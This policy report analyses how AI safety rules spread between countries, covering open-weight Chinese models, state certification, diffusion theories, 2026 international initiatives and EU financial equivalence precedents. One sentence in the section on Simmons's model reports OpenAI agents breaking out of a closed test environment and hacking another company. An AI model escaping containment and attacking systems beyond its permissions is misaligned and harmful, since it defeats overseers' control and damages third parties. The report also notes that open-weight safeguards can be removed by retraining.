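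Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds. The state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China itself is more likely to change their minds. American and British government evaluators rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as lagging significantly, which may be one reason that has not happened yet. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the October proposal as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply, even though it is not doing so now.

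### After the weights are published

Suppose a bank in Kenya downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on its own servers. Before Z.ai published the weights, Beijing could have demanded tests, or delayed or forbidden the release. If a test had found a dangerous ability, Z.ai could have retrained the model before anyone outside the company had a copy.

Publication ends that power over this version. Beijing can make Z.ai delete the files from its website, but the copy in Nairobi and any copies others have put online would remain. If Z.ai later finds a flaw, it can publish a repaired version but can't make the bank install it. The bank can also retrain the model and remove Z.ai's safeguards. A new Chinese rule would apply to Z.ai's next model but wouldn't change the old one. The October draft reflects this limit, since it excludes technology that is already public.

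Kenya, as the host state, also loses some leverage. It could threaten to block Z.ai's app or fine the company, but Z.ai may earn nothing from the bank's copy and have no office in the country. If Kenya wants safety tests, it will have to impose them on the bank and everyone else who runs the model, instead of on one developer. It can find large companies and cloud providers easily enough, but will have trouble finding a small criminal group with rented chips.

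On the other hand, Kenya gains some independence. Its officials can examine the weights without asking Z.ai or Beijing, if they have the skill and the hardware. No foreign government can switch the model off, as happened to British users of Fable 5 in June. Open weights therefore appeal to states worried about losing access, but if one of those states later wants a fault fixed in every copy, those copies are out of reach.

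Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints, the most obvious of which is hardware. Because the strongest models are expensive to run, most users will rent access from a company with a data centre, and the government where that company operates can require it to screen requests or stop offering a model. This works less well for small models, which people can run on cheap machines.

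A model that nobody updates soon falls behind, so the developer's home state regains some leverage with each new version. American chip controls also affect when new versions appear. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American limits on overseas data centres, together with measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against copying through distillation, were delaying models including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Washington can delay a Chinese model, but this does not make it safer.

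Beijing also retains power over the people and companies that build the models. It can investigate a firm that moves abroad, block its sale or refuse to register its next model.

### Do Chinese rules travel with Chinese models?

Chinese models have spread widely because they are cheap, increasingly capable and easy to adapt. Webster notes that developers around the world have built Alibaba's Qwen models into their work. If those models carry Chinese rules with them, the rules are spreading de facto.

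Some of the political content reaches users abroad. Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 and repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. When researchers download a copy and remove the basic filters, the weights still reflect the political slant of the training data, so a developer could not remove it for foreign users just by switching off a filter.

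Wong and Fedasiuk attribute the slant to training data that meets TC260-003. That is plausible, but the standard's effect is hard to separate from the effects of later training or of a Chinese internet the state had already censored. Outsiders usually cannot check, because most of the models described as open in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, come with published weights but no training data.

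Other Chinese rules apply to the company that runs a service, so someone in Kenya who downloads a model does not have to enter it in a Chinese registry, label its output or suspend users' accounts. Webster describes China's rules as especially well developed for services hosted inside the country. Foreigners are therefore more likely to get the political effects of the data rules than the protections that depend on someone supervising the service. A user with enough skill can also change those effects by retraining the model.

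For the rules themselves to spread, other governments would have to enact them. Wong and Fedasiuk think China can encourage this by selling models together with data centres, training and advice. A ministry that buys Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to copy Chinese regulations as well. They report that Chinese firms have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. That figure includes telecom networks and surveillance systems, and it measures sales rather than whether the buyers adopted Chinese AI rules.

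If other countries adopted China's censorship rules, Chinese developers would already comply, but an American developer would have to build a censored version for those countries, censor its answers more generally, or leave those markets. Wong and Fedasiuk expect this to hurt American companies. They are probably right that a separate version would not be worth the cost for small markets.

There is little evidence of adoption so far. China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and has worked on translating its technical standards for use in Southeast Asia. In September 2025 it agreed with ASEAN, the region's main intergovernmental organisation, to launch an AI safety network in 2026. It also filed 505 proposals in 2025 with the two main international bodies for technical standards, many of them about AI and the internet. But proposals are easy to file, and Wong and Fedasiuk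 acknowledge a debate about whether China is mainly trying to file as many as possible. They also allow that China's AI diplomacy may have been "more performative than substantive".

China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the commerce ministry promises members easier technology exports for training programmes, technology sharing and joint work on rules. That would give governments a practical reason to join and to negotiate rules with Beijing. But China's open models limit this incentive, because countries that stay out can still download them. Members would mainly gain easier access to what developers don't publish, such as private installations of restricted models and the know-how to run them.

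## Does home-state control make AI standards easier or harder to spread?

Control by a few home states makes it easier to get a safety practice into the models people use, but harder to get a common rule into many countries' laws. A government that regulates a handful of developers can change products used all over the world. But a rule for all frontier models needs both the United States and China to agree, and neither depends on the other the way German banks depended on New York. In autumn 2026, Canada, Norway, Finland and others began pushing for international standards anyway, so far without the United States or China.

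### Reasons to expect an easier spread

Only a few companies and governments have to agree. Most frontier developers have one of only two home states, whereas the Basel accord needed the consent of a dozen countries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, summarising his book *All Politics Is Global* for Cato Unbound (2007), argues that agreement among the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. If he is right, two governments could settle most questions about AI standards.

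But a small group needs all of its members. When Germany resisted agreeing on bank capital rules, the Americans and British could still use their own agreement, and German banks still needed to do business in New York and London. If China rejects an American testing rule, however, nearly a third of notable models stay outside it, and their developers can keep selling to most of the world.

Developers also tend to serve one model worldwide. When Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 to satisfy the US government, programmers in Nairobi got the same filter as programmers in Ohio. De facto diffusion is fastest in this form because no parliament has to act.

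How much a California rule affects Kenya depends on what the rule requires. If it requires a filter or a change in training, Kenyan users get that with the model, unless the developer switches the filter off in Kenya. If it requires incident reports, those go to officials in California, and Kenyan officials can read only what the developer publishes.

The home state could offer its best models and chips only to countries that adopt its safety rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists access to AI technology and computing power among the possible incentives for joining an international regime. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made a similar proposal at a lunch during the 2026 G7 summit in France, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. They called for a US-led coalition with binding safety rules. Members would get structured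 access to advanced models, and chip controls would exclude adversaries.

All three companies would gain from a coalition that kept Chinese competitors out, so their support is weak evidence that the plan would work. Conditions on access also give little leverage if customers can go elsewhere, and according to the same essay, the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. Washington has so far based its conditions on the customer's nationality, as in the November chip rule, rather than on the customer's safety laws.

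### Certifying states instead of companies

Importing countries could set conditions too. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. It would work like this:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards for how a state oversees its AI developers.
2. The organisation checks whether each state has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them.
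3. It certifies the states that pass.
4. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips to those states.

In one version, a certified state would have to license frontier models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ training operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of California's, so it would include many capable models that California's law does not cover.

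The proposal borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the big markets therefore has to keep its regulator up to standard.

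Certifying states also helps companies protect their secrets. An American regulator would inspect OpenAI and a Chinese one would inspect DeepSeek, so neither company would have to open its laboratory to inspectors from a rival country. States without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

Every government would like others to bear the cost of imposing sanctions. To solve this problem, Trager and colleagues add an option that would require a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. If a major market left, however, others might follow, and the restrictions could break down.

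Tracing the AI used in a product is a harder problem. An aviation authority knows which country an airline comes from, but a customs officer can't tell from a car's brakes which model helped an engineer design them. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they mention records that follow a product along its supply chain. Even with good records, few governments would impose a strict ban on goods from an uncertified United States, because AI now contributes to so much software and design work that the ban would stop a large part of world trade. The threat is therefore much less credible against the two most important home states than against a small one.

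The aviation system works partly because the United States, China and the EU all want foreign airlines to be safe. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests differ more over AI. For example, these powers may try to use inspections to learn one another's secrets. But Trager and colleagues also identify an interest the powers share in keeping smaller groups from threatening them with openly available models. This seems the most promising basis for an agreement.

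The standards themselves could reveal secrets. A good computing threshold depends on how efficient the latest training methods are, though a test of whether a model will help a terrorist may need little inside knowledge. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, much as governments share intelligence with nuclear inspectors while protecting their sources, but they admit that this would be less persuasive.

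The authors wanted a global summit to start the process and the structure to be ready within six months of the summit. The first summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and produced no such process or structure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the summit's binding commitment as a promise to meet again, and argues that rivalry between great powers reduces ambitious proposals to minimal pledges.

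Researchers still discuss certification, though often in a milder form. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional safety treaty, cites the proposal. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, scores states partly on whether their accreditation bodies have joined international arrangements for recognising one another's work. These bodies supervise the auditors who certify companies, so a state could score well on this measure without regulating any AI developers.

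Governments have been more willing to endorse common standards and outside testing than trade restrictions. Neither of the two main joint statements of autumn 2026 includes an import ban. Without a ban, certification would depend on reputation, as Basel's capital rule did. Most countries have no developer whose reputation would benefit.

### Reasons to expect a harder spread

An unwilling home state can block a standard by refusing to join it. Only the home state can order a developer to hand over a model that is still in training, and a standard for testing before release is hard to apply without access to the model. Britain, for example, needed Anthropic's consent for its early tests of Fable 5.

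The block is only partial. The Trump administration has not stopped California from regulating its developers, and American companies can make promises to foreign governments that their own government has not made, as several did in Paris in November. Those promises last only as long as the companies want to keep them and the US government allows it.

Foreign legislators can't copy a rule they can't read, such as the White House's testing framework. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national-security rules because governments frequently keep them unpublished, and an outsider can't distinguish a secret rule from one that doesn't exist. As governments treat more of AI safety as a security matter, foreign legislators will have fewer texts to learn from.

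But the United States also produces public rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and foreign legislators can copy it. The June executive order is also public, though the benchmarks behind it are classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test may give attackers ideas and let developers train their models to pass it.

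Suddenly cutting off allies' access to American models gives them a reason to find other suppliers, and a government trying to depend less on those models has less reason to build its laws around American rules. The German Marshall Fund's essay reports that the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency in early June, shortly before Washington cut off every foreigner, and argues that the shutdown strengthened the political case for European alternatives. Nordic and Baltic ministers later adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty that addressed overreliance on a few providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

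Still, leaving is slow and expensive. The German Marshall Fund's essay argues that full technological sovereignty is neither achievable nor practical, and predicts that Europe will move sensitive security data to its own systems while businesses continue to use American ones. It cites the French and German domestic intelligence agencies, which are replacing the American data company Palantir with European suppliers. Those decisions concern a different company and product, so they show the general direction of European policy more than the effect of the June order. The essay also reports that trust between American and European cybersecurity specialists survived. More than 100 senior American and allied experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

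Most states have no frontier developer to regulate, which is the most important difference from banking for law. The countries that copied Basel's capital rule had banks that could hope to borrow more cheaply as a result. If Thailand adopted a testing rule for frontier models, there would be no comparable Thai companies for the rule to make more attractive, and Thailand would need scarce experts to enforce it on OpenAI.

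If the two home states shared a good rule, most gaps in other countries' laws would do little harm, because a developer that tests its models at home need not repeat the tests for Thailand. The exceptions are gaps in countries where people run open-weight models or rent out large amounts of computing power. Trager and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more countries can host dangerous uses than can build a frontier model.

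### The banking model with numbers

Simmons's model helps identify which AI rules are likely to spread. It compares a follower's gain from copying a rule with the harm to the dominant centre if the follower doesn't copy it. Simmons did not apply the model to AI, so the numbers and placements below are this report's own, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose the follower gains *g* from adopting the rule, at a cost of *c*, and the centre suffers harm *E* if the follower doesn't adopt it. The follower will adopt the rule on its own if *g* is at least *c*. Otherwise, the centre has to make up the shortfall, *c − g*, with threats, help or payments. If we assume for simplicity that this costs the centre *c − g*, it will press the follower only if *E* is greater than *c − g*.

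Suppose a rule places a burden of 5 on a follower, mainly through delays for its developers and salaries for evaluators. The follower gains only 2, from fewer attacks on its own networks. This leaves it worse off by 3, so it won't adopt the rule unaided. If the centre would otherwise suffer harm of 10, it presses the follower to adopt the rule, because spending 3 to avoid 10 is worthwhile. It doesn't press if the harm is only 2.

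In the four AI rules below, the United States is the centre and the follower is a state with at least one capable developer of its own.

| Rule | Gain *g* | Cost *c* | Shortfall | Harm *E* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber testing before release | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | Spreads only if the centre presses |
| Security of model weights | 6 | 4 | none | 8 | Spreads unaided |
| Incident reporting | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Spreads with light pressure |
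| Public transparency | 3 | 2 | none | 1 | Spreads unaided |

Testing AI models for hacking ability resembles the rules against money laundering. A model that is good at hacking can do a lot of damage in the United States wherever its developer is based, but a country that follows the testing standard bears the burden of holding back its own companies' products.

A rule on securing model weights is closer to bank capital rules, because a developer that sells access to its model already wants to protect the weights from theft. Beijing's talk of making leaks of AI technology a national security offence suggests that China sees the benefit without American pressure. A developer that publishes its weights gains little from securing them, so for that developer the rule would belong in a different row of the table.

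Incident reporting is like information sharing between securities regulators. Each government wants to hear about other countries' failures but would rather not publicise its own. The resulting shortfall in reporting is small, though, and two governments can exchange reports without waiting for a worldwide agreement, as securities regulators did with trading records.

Transparency standards are comparable to accounting rules, because some AI developers will publish safety information to reassure corporate customers. This comparison is the least certain, because a Chinese developer that sells mostly at home, or gives its model away, may not have customers who ask for this information.

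The table changes for a country with no developers. Copying any of these rules might cost it 1 in staff and legislation. If foreign developers already follow the rule at home, the country gains almost nothing by copying it, and the United States suffers almost no harm if it doesn't. In that case, the model predicts that the country won't copy the rule and the United States won't press it to.

An American cyber-testing rule could cost China much more than 5, especially if American inspectors wanted to check compliance. At *c* = 15 the shortfall is 13, which is too much for Washington to pay even to prevent harm of 10. Washington would do better to spend the money on defending its own networks or slowing Chinese developers down. American chip policy looks more like this than like an attempt to win China over to a common rule.

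The prediction for cyber testing has not come true so far, even outside China. The US government has pressed its own developers hard on testing, but it has no public testing rule it could ask Britain or South Korea to adopt. Simmons's model begins after the centre has settled its own rule, though the history of bank capital regulation suggests that the centre can settle its rule late.

A deeper difficulty is that *E* measures only the harm to the United States when other countries don't follow its rule. Other countries also suffer when American developers are careless. The German Marshall Fund's essay mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked another company. The victim could as easily have been a hospital in Norway. In such cases, countries without developers want the centre to adopt a stricter rule. Simmons assumes that the centre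 would rather change other countries' rules than its own, so under the model they have little hope of getting one.

### When two great powers disagree

Drezner's theory is useful here because it allows for more than one centre. He defines a great power as a government with a large market. According to *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham*, only the United States and the EU had large enough markets to qualify in the first decade of this century. In Drezner's theory, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree with each other and whether other states are willing to follow.

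| Do the great powers agree? | Are other states willing to follow? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Harmonised standards | Technical management of the internet |
| Yes | No | Club standards, which the great powers write in a small group and press on others | Financial codes after the crises of the 1990s |
| No | Yes, but they choose different sides | Rival standards | Genetically modified (GM) food |
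| No | No | Sham standards | Texts too vague to constrain anyone |

Bank capital standards belong near the top of the table. In 1987 London and New York agreed on a common rule instead of competing for business with looser ones, so a foreign bank that disliked the rule in one centre could not escape it by moving to the other. Britain was then part of the European Community, so the pair does not exactly fit Drezner's definition of two great powers, but the two financial centres had the same effect on everyone else as such a pair would.

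GM food shows what can happen without such a deal. American and European rules differed from the start, and farmers, biotechnology companies and consumer groups had too much at stake to accept the other side's approach. Each government promoted its own rules in friendly international bodies. The United States dominated production and the EU kept tightening its standards, but neither persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between them.

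A rival also makes each follower more expensive to win over. In the earlier example, the shortfall was 3, and the United States would pay it to avoid harm of 10. Suppose China offers the same country cheap models, training and data centres worth 8 if it stays out of the American system. The shortfall rises to 11, which is more than the harm, so pressing the country to join is no longer worthwhile for the United States. China can achieve this without persuading the country that Chinese rules are better.

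On tests for dangerous abilities, the situation between the United States and China now resembles the GM food case more than the bank capital case. China is promoting its World AI Cooperation Organization, while the American developers want a US-led coalition. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that Washington's preference for bilateral deals, together with its tariffs and export controls, may speed the growth of separate, competing AI systems. The two sides' developers would then follow different rules, and importing countries would get the rules that came with the model they chose.

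Global statements that both governments can sign are likely to be what Drezner calls shams, which Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) describes as rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. Similarly, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that every major power says it supports "responsible AI" but avoids constraints that might slow it down.

The two governments could still agree on some subjects. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) matches different standards to different groups of countries:

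- Like-minded countries, including the United States, the EU and Japan, could agree on safety thresholds for frontier models. They would move quickly and have the expertise, but other countries might not accept the result as legitimate.
- A group that included both the United States and China could work on incident response and recovery plans, which build trust and set a minimum level of safety.
- A worldwide body could develop shared methods for understanding how models work. It would have the most legitimacy but would be slow, since the main international standards bodies typically revise a standard only every five years.

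The paper was written before Washington became more secretive, and its first group now looks less like-minded than it did in 2024. Its advice on the United States and China has held up better, because the two governments can warn each other about a runaway AI agent without agreeing on censorship or showing each other their best models.

Drezner's theory also gives some grounds for optimism, though security interests probably outweigh them. The theory predicts the worst deadlocks in old industries whose owners and workers can't easily leave, such as farming. AI developers are young companies that change their methods with every model, so they should find it easier to adjust to a common rule. But the theory is mainly about economic interests, and both governments also see frontier AI as a military and intelligence asset.

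### Can others build a standard without the home states?

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

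The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

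*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. The appeal therefore had the support of neither main home state. A government would also have to pass laws to make testing "mandatory", and the signatories did not promise to do so themselves.

Canada has proposed a permanent body to evaluate AI models before release. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed this "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts on 22 September, The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former central banker who once chaired the Financial Stability Board, had suggested a similar body the week before.

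The comparison with the Financial Stability Board (FSB) is helpful, but it makes the plan look more feasible than it is. The FSB cannot bind its members, so Canada would not need a treaty to start something similar. But the FSB includes both the United States and China, and it leaves the inspection of banks to national regulators. Canada's board would evaluate unreleased models itself, which requires access that only the developers or their home states can give. Without the home states, it would have a more ambitious task than the FSB and less authority behind it.

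The obvious way around an unwilling government is to approach its companies directly. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, France and Japan, which had been missing in September, signed. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

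The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Host states normally have no power over internal use, so the second promise is a gain, at least in principle.

Other commitments are much weaker. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company carry on as before. The declaration has no penalties, and nobody is assigned to check compliance. Governments and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, officials in countries with few experts will at least be able to compare models.

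The United States has resisted mostly by staying away rather than by organising opposition. It signed neither text, and because it prefers bilateral deals, it has little reason to join a large new body. Three of its leading AI companies were still free to sign in Paris. A more hostile administration could do much more damage, for example by keeping unreleased models from foreign evaluators.

Drezner would not expect much from these efforts. In his theory, smaller states can affect how governments negotiate but not the final result, because great powers can move the issue to another forum. When the UN's telecommunications agency was an awkward place to manage internet addresses, the United States and the EU used a private organisation, ICANN, instead. In a follow-up for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner predicted that if there were more great powers, more forums would be created and states would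 switch among them more often. One possible benefit is that forums competing for members would have to improve.

The prediction may understate what a standard can achieve without the home states. Other countries can agree on how to run a safety test and train people to do it. A developer could then use one set of tests for two dozen countries, and an agreed method would already exist if the United States or China later wanted one. Similarly, the Basel Committee's secretariat had drafted most of a definition of capital before the Americans and British took it up.

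Some of these countries also have leverage. The German Marshall Fund's essay notes that the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain, including advanced chipmaking equipment, and that American export controls on AI would not work well without them. They could ask for a say in safety standards in return for their cooperation. None has made that demand in the joint statements, and a country that relies on American protection may be reluctant to do so.

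The campaign has continued since Paris. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2026), issued on 12 November, covers AI security and international governance. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

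The board remains a proposal. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that the world needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The next real opportunity may be Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Andy Burnham, who has replaced Starmer as prime minister, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement, and both the United States and China are members.

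## Has the EU bound foreign financial firms through market access?

The EU has several times made foreign financial firms follow its rules as a condition of serving European customers, and American regulators have changed their own rules at least twice in response. It has been much less successful at moving euro clearing out of London, because European banks do not want to give up the service they get there. The EU's situation in these disputes was somewhat like its situation in AI, where it has a very large market but many of the leading firms are based elsewhere.

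### How equivalence works

Many EU financial laws judge a foreign firm's home state as well as the firm, because a bank can't improve its own supervision the way a toy maker can redesign a toy for the European market. If the European Commission decides that the home state's rules and supervision achieve the same results as the EU's, it declares them equivalent. Firms from that state can then serve EU customers while mainly following their home state's rules.

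Clearing houses are a good example. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a derivative, collects collateral (called margin) from both, and pays one side if the other goes bust. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025), on British clearing houses, applies three tests:

1. The home state's law must hold clearing houses to binding requirements equivalent to the EU's.
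2. The home authority must supervise them and enforce the rules continuously.
3. The home state must have its own equivalent system for recognising foreign clearing houses.

Britain passed the first test easily because it had copied the EU's law into its own when it left. On the third, the European Commission complained that Britain's temporary rules for foreign clearing houses created legal uncertainty, but passed them anyway "at this point in time". So the tests leave the Commission a good deal of discretion. It can also amend, suspend or revoke a decision at any time, which gives a home state a reason not to loosen its rules later.

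### American investment banks, 2002 to 2008

In 2002 the EU adopted the Financial Conglomerates Directive, which required a single supervisor to oversee an entire financial group, across countries and types of business. A supervisor from outside the EU could do this if it met the equivalence standard. *Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) reports that American regulators did not meet it. American firms with business in Europe then pressed their regulators to change, and the regulators substantially revised their rules.

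The gap mainly affected independent investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers. The SEC, the American securities regulator, supervised their brokerage subsidiaries but had no programme for supervising the parent companies until 2004, when it created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Joining was voluntary, and a bank that joined could use its own models to calculate how much capital its brokerage needed. The five largest independent investment banks all joined.

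Of the five investment banks, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had needed buyers by late September 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that month and said that voluntary regulation had not worked.

This is the clearest case of the EU getting a home regulator to act, but it also shows the risk of relying on that regulator. European officials could check whether the SEC had suitable rules and powers, but they could hardly check in advance whether it would stop Lehman from taking too much risk. The banks had a second reason to join, since using their own models could reduce the capital they needed. The EU's demand probably explains the programme's timing, but not all of its contents.

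### Accounting standards, 2002 to 2007

In 2002, the EU decided that companies listed on its exchanges would have to use international accounting standards from 2005. The SEC still insisted on American rules for foreign companies listed in New York, as it had with Daimler-Benz. Bach and Newman report that by 2004 American regulators were promoting convergence between the two sets of standards. In November 2007, the SEC agreed to let foreign companies file accounts under the international standards without reconciling them to American rules.

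The order of events suggests European influence. The EU's decision immediately gave the international standards a large group of users, and European regulators could threaten sanctions up to excluding American companies from their markets. But a private international body, not the EU, had written the standards, and the SEC accepted that body's text rather than the EU's slightly amended version. American exchanges also had their own reason to make listing easier for foreign companies.

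The SEC made this concession to European companies in the American market. American companies still had to use American rules at home, so the EU had opened a foreign market to its own firms more than it had exported a rule.

### Hedge funds, 2009 to 2011

After the financial crisis, France and Germany wanted binding EU rules for the managers of hedge funds and other lightly regulated investment funds. Britain opposed them. Four-fifths of the EU's managers of such funds were based in Britain, according to Quaglia's *Regulatory power, post-crisis transatlantic disputes and the network structure*, and many of them ran funds based outside the EU for tax reasons. The American treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, also wrote to European officials to object.

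The EU agreed on the directive in 2010 and published it in 2011. Prabhakar calls it a decisive victory for France, which had "no real hedge fund industry", and attributes that victory to the voting procedure. The Basel Committee needs consensus, but EU governments pass most financial laws by weighted majority, so France could assemble a coalition and outvote Britain.

Quaglia presents the result as a compromise. France and Germany had wanted strict conditions for managers and funds from outside the EU, and the SEC had said it probably could not meet the draft's equivalence criteria. The final text was softer, and let foreign funds go on selling in individual member states under each state's own rules until the EU introduced a "passport" for the whole market. For a fund to get the passport, its home country would need to have a supervisory cooperation agreement with the EU, be off the international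 money-laundering blacklist and have suitable tax agreements. The EU and the United States signed a cooperation agreement in 2013, but the EU then delayed the passport for American funds on the advice of its markets supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

The two accounts are compatible, because France largely got its way on the rules for managers inside the EU but made concessions on the terms of access for outsiders. The directive is therefore weaker evidence that the EU has bound foreign firms through market access than it first seems. Britain was still a member state, so the EU bound managers in London through ordinary legislation, as a home jurisdiction. It could reach American managers only as a host jurisdiction, and they got milder terms. Their home regulator did not have to adopt the directive.

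### Euro clearing since Brexit

Brexit made the City of London a foreign financial centre, no longer under EU law. The European Commission says that one British clearing house handles more than 90 percent of the euro interest rate derivatives that dealers trade privately and then clear. ESMA's *First Annual Report of the Joint Monitoring Mechanism* (2026) gives figures for late 2024 that imply a smaller share, about 81 percent of contracts with a total notional value of €175 trillion.

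This worries European officials because a London clearing house could demand more collateral from EU banks in a crisis, or mark down the EU government bonds they had pledged. If the clearing house itself were failing, British authorities might not share the EU's priorities. The obvious remedy was to let equivalence lapse, so that EU banks would have to clear somewhere else. The Commission has repeatedly put that off:

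- In September 2020 it granted equivalence until 30 June 2022.
- In February 2022 it extended this to 30 June 2025.
- In January 2025 it extended it again, to 30 June 2028.

The European Commission made the first equivalence decision to avoid the shock of an abrupt cut-off. It made the second because a working group had found that June 2022 was too soon to build up enough clearing capacity in the EU. According to EU Reporter's *European Commission grants the UK three additional years of equivalence for clearing*, Mairead McGuinness, then the EU's financial services commissioner, still called over-reliance on British clearing houses a risk to financial stability. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *EU Commission grants equivalence to the UK CCP for a further three years* called the latest extension "a tactical delay and no more".

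The second extension came with a rule that, since June 2025, has required EU firms with enough of these trades to keep a working account at an EU clearing house. Those with more than €6 billion of cleared positions must also clear a representative set of trades there. By February 2026, about 500 firms had reported that the rule applied to them, and they held more than 90 percent of EU firms' positions in the products it covers.

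ESMA's *Preliminary Assessment of the Effectiveness of the Active Account Requirement* (2026) found that the requirement had a modest effect. British clearing houses' share of the margin that EU clearing members posted at British and EU clearing houses fell from 58 percent at the end of 2024 to 51 percent a year later. This was mainly because members posted more in the EU; the amount in London did not fall much. Some smaller firms moved all their positions, while the largest banks hardly changed their clearing habits. In some products, British clearing houses still handled more than 90 percent of volume.

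ISDA, the derivatives industry's main association, cites an estimate that Eurex, the German rival to London's LCH, took 5.1 percent of euro clearing from LCH in the year to the third quarter of 2025. But Risk.net reported in *Many Eurex accounts remain inactive as reporting deadline looms* that more than 80 percent of the euro swap accounts investment firms had opened at Eurex were still unused.

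### Why is London hard to replace?

Margin is a large part of why banks have kept clearing euro swaps in London. Suppose a bank has one swap in euros and another in dollars, and each would need €10 million of margin on its own. If losses on one usually come with gains on the other, a clearing house that holds both might ask for only €4 million in total. If the bank moves the euro swap to Frankfurt, each clearing house holds only one swap and asks for €10 million. The bank must then post €16 million more in collateral, although its overall risk is the same. Clearing houses that handle more currencies and products can offer more of these savings, which gives London's large clearing houses an advantage.

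Traders also want to be where other traders are, and many of those are beyond the EU's reach. In 2024, euro-area firms accounted for only about 5 percent of trading in futures on Euribor, the main euro interbank interest rate, according to a European Central Bank analysis that ESMA published. An EU rule could move all of that trading and still leave traders outside the EU with a good reason to stay in London. Some European firms told ESMA that contracts or supervisors require them to price their swaps from London data, which makes clearing elsewhere riskier.

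The EU gained something from equivalence. ESMA directly supervises the most important British clearing houses and has a right to continuous information about them, and Britain has a reason to keep its clearing rules close to the EU's. A bank with a working account in the EU can also use it in an emergency. But the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the whole financial system, points out that the account rule does not change how Britain regulates its clearing houses. It has called this their "rulebook power".

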